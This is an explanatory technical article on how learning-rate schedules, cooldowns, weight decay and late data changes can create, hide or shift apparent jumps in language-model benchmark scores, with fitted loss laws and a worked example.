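# How learning-rate schedules and weight decay create, hide or shift apparent jumps in AI capability

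## What a training schedule is and what counts as a capability jump

SmolLM2, a small open language model, scored 4.32% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths word problems, after training on 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored 4.62% after 8 trillion, 10.01% after 10 trillion and 32.60% when training ended at 11 trillion (*SmolLM2*, 2025). Over the last trillion tokens, its developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, from its peak to zero.

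A late rise like this may mean that the model gained a new ability. It may also come, partly or entirely, from changes developers make to the training settings during the run. They usually plan the main change as a schedule, a rule that sets the learning rate at each step. In SmolLM2's case, the data may also have contributed, because the developers introduced their best mathematical data just as the learning rate began to fall. Anyone who uses such a curve to judge a model or forecast the next one has to decide how much each cause contributed.

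### How a model learns and how developers measure it

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights; SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion. Given some text, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary affects anything counted per token. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) presents a model built for Tamil whose vocabulary uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, compared with 9.44 for the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family.

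Training lowers the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token of a text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-2.2}$, or about 11%. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and computes the loss and its gradient. The gradient describes how the loss would change if any one weight moved a little. A gradient step then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate scales the move. SmolLM2's batches held about 2 million tokens, so training on 11 trillion tokens took roughly 5.5 million steps.

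During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given step, and test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The results should be compared with the score a model would get by guessing. That score is 25% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, and almost zero on GSM8K, because the model has to produce a number. The SmolLM2 developers tested one checkpoint at the end of each training stage. In the table, MATH is a set of mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K, and HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a scene.

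| Tokens so far | Learning rate | Maths share of the stage's data | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | peak | none | 4.32 | 2.10 | 29.62 | 66.17 |
| 8 trillion | peak | 5% | 4.62 | 2.78 | 37.96 | 65.29 |
| 10 trillion | peak | about 10% | 10.01 | 4.52 | 42.54 | 66.29 |
| 11 trillion | zero | 14% | 32.60 | 11.54 | 48.87 | 69.26 |

A jump is a rise in score that is steep compared with the stretch of training before it. The GSM8K score fits this definition because it rose by 0.15 points per trillion tokens between 6 and 8 trillion, 2.7 per trillion in the next stage and 22.6 per trillion in the last. MMLU is a less clear case because its score had already risen 8 points between 6 and 8 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was constant. With only one test per stage, nobody can tell whether the GSM8K score rose evenly through the last trillion tokens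 or suddenly at some point within them.

### Learning-rate schedules

Most runs open with a warmup, because the gradients of a freshly initialised model are large and can make training unstable. The learning rate $\eta$ rises in a straight line from zero to its peak over the first $N_w$ steps:

$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{n}{N_w}, \qquad n < N_w.$$

What follows the warmup differs. Cosine decay lowers the learning rate along half a wave until the run reaches its horizon, the total length $N$ that the developers chose at the start. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the rule as

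$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(n-N_w)}{N-N_w}\right).$$

This schedule was standard for language models for years, usually with a final learning rate of 10% of the peak (Hägele et al., 2024, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*).

The main alternative is the constant-then-cooldown schedule. Many papers call it warmup-stable-decay or WSD; Hägele and colleagues avoid that name because "decay" already has another meaning in "weight decay". After the warmup the learning rate stays at its peak, and only in the last $N_c$ steps, the cooldown, does it fall:

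$$\eta(n) = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max} & N_w \le n \le N-N_c \\ f(n)\,\eta_{\max} & n > N-N_c \end{cases}$$

The function $f$ falls from 1 to 0. If $s = (n-N+N_c)/N_c$ is the fraction of the cooldown completed, the linear form, which SmolLM2 used, is $f = 1-s$. Another form, $f = 1-\sqrt{s}$, drops faster at first. A quarter of the way through the cooldown, it has halved the learning rate, while the linear form is at 75% of the peak. Some developers stop above zero, as Kumaresan and colleagues did at a tenth of the peak.

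Over the last tenth of a run, a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak learning rate lowers the rate only from about 12% of the peak to 10%. A constant-then-cooldown schedule with a cooldown of that length lowers it from the peak to zero over the same period. A cosine run therefore spreads any effect of the falling learning rate on scores over most of the curve, while a constant-then-cooldown run concentrates it at the end.

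The two kinds of run nevertheless reach nearly the same final performance. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.1 billion parameters (weights) on 1 trillion tokens under cosine, linear and constant-then-cooldown schedules. The final losses were essentially equal, but under the constant-then-cooldown schedule the loss was higher for most of the run and then dropped rapidly. Hägele and colleagues found the same with a larger model, of 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 46.26 on a group of benchmarks under cosine, 46.20 under a linear cooldown and 46.23 under a square-root cooldown. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), however, reports that lowering the learning rate linearly over the whole run consistently beats constant-then-cooldown when both runs have the same planned length. These comparisons concern final performance, but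 people identify jumps from the shape of the curve during training, which depends heavily on the schedule.

*ScheduleFree+* explains this with a common analogy in which a river runs along the bottom of a steep valley and height represents loss. At a high learning rate, the model moves down the river but keeps bouncing off the valley walls, so its measured loss stays high even while it makes progress. Lowering the learning rate reduces the bouncing, and the loss falls to the level of the river.

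One practical advantage of the constant stretch is that developers don't have to decide in advance when to stop. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe training a Japanese model with 8 billion parameters this way. They kept one main run going at the peak learning rate. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they made an annealed fork by copying a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate on the copy, while the main run continued unchanged.

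One more quantity is useful for comparing runs, the summed learning rate:

$$S(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\eta(i).$$

The summed learning rate is a rough measure of how far training has moved the weights. SmolLM2's peak learning rate was $5\times10^{-4}$, so 5 million steps at the peak add up to about 2,500, while the half million steps of its linear cooldown add 125. GSM8K rose from 10% to 33% during the cooldown, which accounts for 9% of the run's tokens but less than 5% of its summed learning rate.

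### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which keeps them from growing without limit. In AdamW, the optimizer behind most of these runs, the rule for one weight $w$ is

$$w_{n+1} = (1-\eta_n\lambda)\,w_n - \eta_n u_n,$$

where $u_n$ is the direction that the optimizer derives from the gradients and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Each step multiplies the weight by one minus the learning rate times the decay strength and then adds the gradient step. Because $\eta_n$ appears in both places, the schedule controls the shrinkage too.

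Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion model with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, so weight decay removes 0.003% of a weight at each step at the peak. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient steps would halve in about 23,000 steps, and the first phase of the run lasted 3 million. Over a longer stretch, the shrinkage factor is approximately $e^{-\lambda \Delta S}$, where $\Delta S$ is the sum of the learning rates over that stretch. Their cooldown took 100,000 steps in the square-root form, which averages a third of the peak, so $\Delta S$ is 10 and a weight without gradient steps would keep 37% of its size. At the full learning rate, it would keep 5% after the same number of steps. A cooldown under AdamW therefore both makes the gradient steps smaller and weakens the pull towards zero, and a comparison of runs with and without a cooldown mixes the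 two effects unless the developers adjust $\lambda$ to compensate. The strength of that pull also matters for grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the model has memorised its training examples.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about sudden gains mostly in terms of model size, before they paid much attention to schedules. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called skills "emergent abilities" if small models lack them and they appear abruptly once models pass a certain size or amount of computation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one of their examples, modular arithmetic. Small models appear unable to do it, and accuracy begins to climb suddenly once training takes more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

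Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the abruptness might be a mirage produced by how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of them must be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. The score is then $p^{10}$, which stays low for a long stretch and then climbs steeply as $p$ improves steadily. It rises only from 0.1% to 11% as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then reaches 60% when $p$ is 0.95.

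Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of texts and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve benchmarks. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored alike. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, the models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved. This result is harder to attribute to the choice of metric, because the threshold remained when Du and colleagues retested MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two smooth measures, one of them the probability of the correct option. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their texts and vocabulary, so it would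 not carry over to a model with another tokenizer.

The schedule can also produce an apparent jump when a capability emerges only once the loss falls below a threshold. A cooldown lowers the loss quickly, so a model just above the threshold when the cooldown begins will cross it within a short stretch of training, and a score that had been at chance will start to rise.

In 2026 the dispute is still open, though it has narrowed. Scoring rules clearly create some jumps, but they cannot account for all of them, since in some experiments the probability of the right answer itself jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers disagree on how unpredictable such jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will help. Jumps can also happen without any change in training. In one of the report's examples, models became sharply better at adding large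 numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

### Jumps across sizes and jumps within a run

Wei and colleagues compared different models, so each point on their curves is a separate model, normally at the end of its training. A curve like SmolLM2's follows one model through time. If every model in a comparison of sizes has completed its cooldown, the learning rate is at the same stage of its schedule at every point and cannot produce a step between them, but within a single run it can differ from one point to the next.

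The two kinds of jump may still have a common source. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They gave the models short tasks, such as repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text, and recorded the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token highest. The probability of that token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The step at which this happened varied from seed to seed and was earlier on average in larger models. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models had not succeeded when training ended at step 143,000, while all ten runs succeeded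 at both 160 and 410 million parameters. A comparison of only the finished models would therefore show an ability that small models often lack and large ones have, but part of this apparent size threshold reflects which runs learned the task before training stopped.

### Creating, hiding and shifting a jump

To tell whether a schedule is responsible for a jump, we need to know what would have happened under a different schedule, and a single curve rarely shows that. A schedule can be responsible in different ways, and each requires its own comparison.

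A schedule creates a jump if the jump is absent when developers hold the learning rate constant on the same data. Comparing the main run of LLM-jp-4 with its forks comes close to this test. Liu and colleagues ended forks at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, each after a cooldown of roughly 210 billion tokens. In every fork, benchmark scores rose rapidly soon after the learning rate began to fall, whereas they improved steadily in the main run. Because this happened at three quite different points in training, the cooldown is a more likely cause than each fork having been about to learn something new.

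Real runs most often break the "on the same data" condition. When Kumaresan and colleagues began the cooldown of their Tamil model, they also changed the data mix and doubled the length of text the model sees at once. The training loss dropped, but they state that the curve can't show how much each of the three changes contributed. SmolLM2's jump on GSM8K is confounded in the same way.

Some jumps that pass the test are not caused by the schedule. Li and colleagues reported that their main model, with 1.9 billion parameters, stayed around 26 on MMLU and 27 on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval for its first trillion training tokens. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to roughly 33 and 36, although the learning rate was constant and the data mixture had not changed. They have no explanation for the rise, but a cooldown could not have caused it because the cooldown had not begun.

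A schedule hides an ability if a short cooldown would reveal it. Hiding an ability and creating a jump are often the same event. The steep rise in an LLM-jp-4 fork is a jump that the cooldown created in the curve, and it is also evidence that the checkpoint at the fork was better than its score. The cooldown has to be short because the model keeps training during it, and the longer it lasts relative to the run, the more the model may have learned in that time. The 210-billion-token cooldown was a tenth of the run at the first fork and a thirtieth at the last. Comparing the fork with the main run at the same token count removes most of this problem.

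A schedule shifts a jump if the same jump comes at another step under a different schedule. Whether a schedule appears to create a jump or only shift it depends partly on the length of the control run. Suppose a cooldown pushes the loss below a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found, and a score rises sharply. If a control run at constant learning rate stops at the same token count and shows no jump, the schedule appears to have created it. But if the control run had continued, its loss might have crossed the same threshold a few hundred billion tokens later, and we would conclude that the cooldown only brought the jump forward.

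Chance also affects when a jump appears. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, the jump came at different times in runs that differed only in their random seed. A single run under each of two schedules is therefore weak evidence that the schedule shifted the jump, unless the gap between the runs is much larger than the spread between seeds.

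## Calculating how much of a sudden gain the falling learning rate explains

Control runs at a constant learning rate are expensive, and most published curves are reported without one. Since 2024, researchers have had formulas that predict a model's loss at every step from its learning-rate schedule. With a fitted formula, anyone can estimate the loss a missing control run would have shown. The formulas predict only loss, so estimating a test score takes another calculation with less reliable assumptions.

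### Why the loss falls with the learning rate

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, gave a mathematical form to the picture of a river in a steep valley. Their simplest case has two weights, $x$ across the valley and $y$ along its floor:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2 - y,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the walls. Because each gradient comes from a single batch, every step carries a random error, here with variance $\sigma^2$. Along the floor the slope always points the same way and the steps add up, which means that progress depends on the summed learning rate. Across the valley, each step pulls $x$ back towards the floor by a fraction $\eta\gamma$ of its distance, and the random error throws it off again by an amount proportional to $\eta$. The two effects balance when the average of $x^2$ is about $\eta\sigma^2/2\gamma$. Steeper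 walls keep the weight closer to the floor, but each unit of distance then costs more loss, so $\gamma$ cancels out. What remains is an extra loss proportional to the learning rate:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx L_{\text{floor}}(S) + c\,\eta\,\sigma^2.$$

Here $S$ is the summed learning rate and $c$ grows with the number of steep directions. The second term is extra measured loss that lasts as long as the learning rate stays high. Wen and colleagues proved that in a suitably shaped cooldown, this extra loss stays below a bound that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The proof assumes a straight valley floor, noise only across the valley, and plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

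They also looked for the valley in a real model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it at a constant learning rate to 25 billion tokens, then blended the weights of the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens in varying proportions. Along the line between the two checkpoints, the loss fell and then rose, as expected if they sat on opposite walls of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

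In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate to zero over 6,600 steps, using cooldowns of many shapes. The validation perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, closely followed the shape of the learning rate, though the final perplexity differed between cooldowns.

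To find out why, Dremov and colleagues repeated each cooldown with the same data in different orders and averaged the models' weights. The gap in loss between a typical model and the averaged one measures how widely the runs scatter. Runs scattered more when the learning rate stayed high for longer, but their average came closer to a better solution found by training longer. Shapes that dropped early gave consistent models that had made less progress toward that solution. The two best shapes were intermediate. One was the square-root form, and the other falls at once to 70% of the peak and then declines in a straight line.

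Their plots of the loss around the weights show a valley at the start of the cooldown, a fainter one halfway through and only a basin at the end. They also found that changing AdamW's internal averaging during the cooldown could matter as much as changing the cooldown's shape. Two cooldowns with the same learning-rate curve can therefore produce drops of different sizes, and the formulas below can't account for this difference because they don't include the averaging settings.

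*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) discusses the valley explanation alongside one from convex optimisation, the theory of minimising bowl-shaped functions. According to the summary of that work in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), a standard upper bound on the loss at the last step already has the shape of a constant-then-cooldown curve. A sharp late drop is therefore poor evidence for a valley, and the blended checkpoints and the plots are better evidence.

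The shape of the loss around the weights also changes during training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports the curvature of the loss while the learning rate falls linearly. The strongest negative curvature, in the direction where the loss bends downwards most sharply, fell in magnitude from about 850 to between 56 and 540 once the learning rate was below half its peak. A model in cooldown is therefore doing more than settling to the bottom of a fixed valley, and the numbers for any calculation have to come from measured loss curves.

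### The annealing law

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted such curves with a formula that has two moving parts:

$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2.$$

$S_1$ is the summed learning rate, and its term describes the slow improvement that comes from training further. $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of training would remove. $S_2$, the annealing area, describes the extra improvement from lowering the learning rate. It comes from a running memory $m$ of recent drops:

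$$m_i = \lambda\,m_{i-1} + (\eta_{i-1}-\eta_i), \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i.$$

Each drop in the learning rate enters the memory at full size and is then multiplied by $\lambda = 0.999$ at every step. A drop of size $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the annealing area $S_2$ after one step and a total of $632\,\delta$ after a thousand, and the total approaches $1{,}000\,\delta$. If the learning rate never changes, $S_2$ stays at zero and the formula is an ordinary power law. If developers raise the learning rate again, $S_2$ shrinks and can turn negative, which raises the predicted loss.

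Tissue and colleagues added the memory because the loss responds late to changes in the learning rate. They lowered the learning rate linearly over 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps, then raised it again over 5,000 steps. The loss kept falling for some time after the learning rate began to rise, and the lag was more pronounced after a steeper fall. They suspected AdamW, which keeps its own running averages, but changing the length of the longer average left the loss curves almost identical, and they did not find the cause. Because of this lag, an improvement that continues for about a thousand steps after the learning rate levels off above zero can still be due to the schedule.

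The main experiment used a model with 594 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and batches of 4 million tokens. Tissue and colleagues fitted the law to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with cosine decay:

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

They then used it to predict runs of 60,000 steps under schedules that were not part of the fit, including a constant-then-cooldown schedule and one that raised and lowered the learning rate several times. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats.

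The law also predicted that a square-root cooldown would beat a cosine-shaped one when the cooldown takes up 10% of the run but lose to it at 50%. New runs of 50,000 steps confirmed this, contradicting an earlier finding by Hägele and colleagues, who had reported that the square-root cooldown beats the alternatives whatever its length.

The constants hold only for a particular combination of model, texts, batch size and peak learning rate, so another run needs its own fit. The memory also needs checking, because it is measured in steps rather than tokens. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which applies the annealing area to models that handle both images and text, uses a factor of 0.996, so a drop takes effect over roughly 250 steps instead of 1,000.

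The law has a more basic flaw at the very end of a cooldown. Its memory term keeps lowering the predicted loss even when the learning rate is zero and the weights can no longer move, so the law can overstate the last part of the drop. Tissue and colleagues tried a version that weights the memory term by the current learning rate. It fitted about as well as the original, and they kept the simpler form.

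### Laws that fit better

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, changed how the benefit of a drop arrives. In one of their experiments, they trained at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for 8,000 steps, cut it at once to $9\times10^{-5}$ and continued. They compared the loss with that of a constant-rate run at the same summed learning rate. The gap grew from zero to about 0.09 nats, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Under the annealing law, the gap should close in on its final value exponentially, but the measured one had a much longer tail. Their multi-power law therefore gives each drop a power-law response:

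$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k\right)^{-\beta}\right].$$

$S_k$ is the sum of the learning rates since the drop at step $k$. The bracketed term starts near zero and approaches one, giving the share of the benefit realized so far. This share depends on $S_k$, not on the number of steps, so it stops growing once the learning rate is zero.

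Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to the same three short runs at each of three model sizes, then used them to predict runs under new schedules, some three times as long.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean error of the annealing law (nats) | Mean error of the multi-power law (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

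The multi-power law is more accurate in every comparison, by between 17% and 44%, and it tracks the loss more closely during a linear cooldown. It has seven fitted constants, while the annealing law has four plus a chosen memory factor. Either law is adequate for estimating the total size of a typical drop, which is several hundredths of a nat. The choice matters more when asking when the loss fell within the cooldown, or when the learning rate drops in one step. Both laws have limits. For example, the multi-power law became less accurate as Luo and colleagues raised the peak learning rate.

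*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the delay by deriving the loss curve for a much simpler learner than a language model. In its formula, each step adds noise in proportion to the learning rate, and later training gradually erases it. When the learning rate falls, new steps immediately add less noise, but the old noise takes further training to disappear, so the loss falls with a delay. Rearranged, the formula is nearly equivalent to the multi-power law. For a constant learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, it gives an extra loss proportional to $\eta/B$, which agrees with the valley account because larger batches make gradients less noisy.

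A larger batch should then have the same effect as a lower learning rate. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, tested this on small GPT-style models by changing either the learning rate or the batch size while keeping their ratio on the same path. The loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the summed learning rate. A jump after an increase in batch size is therefore as suspect as one after a cooldown, even if the learning rate never changed.

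The largest improvement in fit came from accounting for the size of the weights. A step of a given length changes large weights proportionally less than small ones, so *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divided the learning rate by the overall size of each weight matrix. Liu, Zheng and colleagues put this effective learning rate into the formula of Li, Chen and colleagues and fitted it to four runs of a 124-million-parameter model. On four further runs with new schedules, the typical error fell from 0.0239 to 0.0133 nats. On two runs that held the size of the weights fixed, which none of the fitted runs did, it fell from 0.2508 to 0.0212 nats.

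Weight decay also enters this calculation because it changes the effective learning rate. Without weight decay the weights keep growing, so the effective rate falls even when the plotted rate is constant, and part of the cooldown's benefit arrives early and unnoticed. Weight decay keeps the effective rate higher, which raises the loss at first but lets the model make more progress, and the loss shows that progress only when the learning rate comes down. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this by training one model with a weight decay of 0.1 and another with none, adjusting only the second model's learning rate so that the effective rates matched. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 nats on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 nats between runs that differ only in random seed.

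Researchers have not settled on one formula. *Puro-2B* (2026) refits the multi-power law with an effective learning rate for one group of weights, while the work on image-and-text models still uses the annealing area. The annealing law remains the easiest to calculate by hand, and the constants needed for a complete example are public.

### A worked example

Take the published fit and a run of 60,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, in which the last 6,000 steps are a linear cooldown to zero. Tissue and colleagues count the warmup as if it had run at the peak, so $S_1$ is $54{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 10.8$ when the cooldown begins. $S_2$ is still zero, and the loss is

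$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\times 10.8^{-0.550} = 2.744.$$

The learning rate averages half its peak during the cooldown, which adds $6{,}000\times0.0001 = 0.6$ to $S_1$. It drops by $\delta = 0.0002/6{,}000$ at each step. For $n$ equal drops, the memory adds up to

$$S_2 = \frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}\left[n - \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda^{n})}{1-\lambda}\right],$$

which is 0.1668 for $n = 6{,}000$. The final loss is

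$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\times 11.4^{-0.550} - 0.411\times 0.1668 = 2.672.$$

The same formulas give the points in between, and setting $S_2$ to zero gives the control run that nobody trained.

| Step | Learning rate | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Loss with cooldown | Loss at constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | 0.00020 | 10.80 | 0 | 2.744 | 2.744 |
| 55,500 | 0.00015 | 11.06 | 0.024 | 2.732 | 2.742 |
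| 57,000 | 0.00010 | 11.25 | 0.068 | 2.713 | 2.741 |
| 58,500 | 0.00005 | 11.36 | 0.117 | 2.693 | 2.739 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 11.40 | 0.167 | 2.672 | 2.737 |

The loss falls by 0.072 nats during the cooldown. At a constant rate it would have fallen by 0.0065 over the same steps, so the falling learning rate accounts for about 0.065, or 91% of the drop. The law's mean error is much smaller, at 0.005 nats. The memory delays the improvement, so only 16% of it has occurred a quarter of the way through the cooldown. The flaw at zero learning rate appears if the program keeps running after the cooldown ends, when the law would predict a further fall of 0.014 nats even though the model's weights had stopped moving.

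At step 60,000, the cooled-down model's loss is 2.4% lower than that of the constant-rate run. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a cooldown improved the loss by a similar amount, a constant 2.45%, in models that fill in or correct many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. The agreement may be partly luck, since the training settings differ, but it suggests that the example is not unusual.

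A constant-rate run would eventually reach 2.672 as well. Setting $S_2$ to zero and solving for $S_1$ gives

$$S_1 = \left(\frac{0.429}{2.672-2.628}\right)^{1/0.550} \approx 63,$$

which at 0.0002 per step means about 315,000 steps. (The unrounded final loss is 2.67195, and rounding it earlier changes the result slightly.) By this reckoning, 6,000 steps of cooldown do the work of about 261,000 further steps at the peak rate. That figure lies far outside the range of the fit, which rests on runs of 20,000 steps, with tests at 60,000. It is also fragile, because it depends on the small difference between the target and $L_0$. If the true $L_0$ were lower or higher by 0.005 nats, with the other constants unchanged, the answer would be about 260,000 or 390,000 steps. The safe reading is that the constant-rate run would need several times as many steps.

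How sudden the drop looks depends on when the cooldown happens. In the example, the loss falls ten times as fast during the cooldown as in the 1,000 steps before it. If the same 6,000-step cooldown began at step 10,000 instead, the loss would fall by 0.108 nats, which is more than in the example. But the rate of decline would barely change, from 0.0175 nats per 1,000 steps before the cooldown to 0.018 during it, so the loss curve would show no apparent jump. Only 38% of the drop would be due to the schedule, because a run with a constant learning rate would still be improving quickly. The annealing term is the same in both cases, but it stands out late in training because ordinary progress has slowed.

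### From a drop in loss to a jump in score

A fall of 0.072 nats is only 2.6% of the loss, yet it can multiply a test score. As in the earlier ten-token example, the probability of a particular answer of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, here each one given the tokens before it. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, then

$$P(\text{answer}) = e^{-(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_n)}.$$

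If the loss on every token of an $n$-token answer falls by $g$, the probability of the whole answer is multiplied by $e^{ng}$. With $g = 0.072$ and $n = 20$, the factor is $e^{1.44}$, or about 4.2. A model that gave fully correct answers 5% of the time would then give them 21% of the time. Over the same 6,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the factor would be 1.14 and the score would reach 5.7%. With $g = 0.072$, the factor rises from 1.07 for a one-token answer to 37 for a 50-token answer.

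This calculation assumes that each question has exactly one acceptable answer, that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, and that partly correct answers get no credit. It also assumes that every token of every answer gains as much as the average token of the validation text. The starting score has to be below 24%, or the result would exceed 100%. The tokens don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account.

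Most of these assumptions fail on real benchmarks. Many tests use the model's top-ranked token at each step instead of drawing one at random. A small gain then corrects an answer only where the right token was just behind the top-ranked one. Mathematics problems can have many correct solutions, and the score depends on their combined probability. The score on a multiple-choice test depends on whether the right option is more probable than the others, so it doesn't change if the probabilities of all the options rise by the same factor.

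The cooldown may also improve factual answers less than it improves average text. Wen and colleagues argue that the steep walls of the valley come from tokens that are inherently uncertain, such as the word after "I am", while nearly certain tokens, such as those that complete a fact, lie along the floor. In an artificial language of cities and names, they showed that the loss was steep for cities whose inhabitants had varied names and flat for cities where almost everyone had the same name. Their model learned the predictable names while the learning rate was constant, and the cooldown mainly improved its predictions of the uncertain ones. If the same holds for real text, the cooldown lowers the loss on the tokens of a short factual answer by less than 0.072 nats each, and the factor of 4.2 is too high.

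Uneven gains can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the 20-token answers gain nothing and the other half gain 0.144 nats per token, so the average gain is still 0.072. The probability of each answer that improves is multiplied by 17.8. If all the answers started at the same low probability, the average score rises by a factor of 9.4.

Results from Luo and colleagues show that the same improvement in loss can affect benchmark scores unevenly. They used their law to find a schedule that lowered the final loss by more than 0.02 nats compared with cosine decay. The score rose from 46.54 to 48.71 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, from 37.12 to 37.74 on HellaSwag, and from 48.44 to 50.30 on C3, a Chinese reading test. It fell from 65.13 to 65.07 on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks. The LAMBADA result, a relative rise of 4.7%, is near what the formula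 gives for a two-token answer, while the PIQA result is what we would expect if the lower loss helped both options equally. Because this is a single comparison, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance.

The formula can also be used in reverse to check whether a jump is too large for the schedule to explain. SmolLM2's score on GSM8K rose by a factor of 3.26 in its last stage, which corresponds to 1.18 nats over a whole answer. Spread over a worked solution of 100 tokens, that is 0.012 nats per token, well within what a cooldown can deliver. A rise from 0.01% to 30% would need 8 nats, or 0.08 per token over the same 100 tokens. For a 20-token answer it would need 0.4 per token, several times the drop in the worked example. The falling learning rate alone could therefore have produced SmolLM2's jump, but so could the new mathematical data.

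## Separating the cooldown from the new data that comes with it

SmolLM2's late rise on GSM8K could have come from the falling learning rate or from the mathematical data added at the same time, and we cannot determine which from the loss. The same uncertainty applies to many recent models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes better data during the cooldown as a key characteristic of the constant-then-cooldown schedule. Developers save their best data for this stage, often called mid-training, because they have little of it and expect the model to forget less of what it trains on last.

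The Tamil model Agaram 2.5B is an extreme case because its learning rate, data and context length (the amount of text the model processes at once) all changed together. Kumaresan and colleagues cut the number of datasets from 63 to 27 and added instruction data (example requests with answers), which made up 23% of the new mix. The learning rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak over the 12,398 steps of the cooldown.

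We can't tell from the loss curve how much each of the three changes contributed, but the timing gives a clue. The last validation loss before the cooldown was 2.441, and the first one reported during it, after 1,000 steps, was 2.080. By then the learning rate had fallen by only 7%, so it can explain very little of the 0.36-nat drop. Much of the drop may not be an improvement, because Kumaresan and colleagues used different held-out texts for the two stages and warn that the losses are not comparable. Over the remaining 11,400 steps, the loss on the cooldown's held-out texts fell by another 0.18 nats, and all three changes could have contributed to that.

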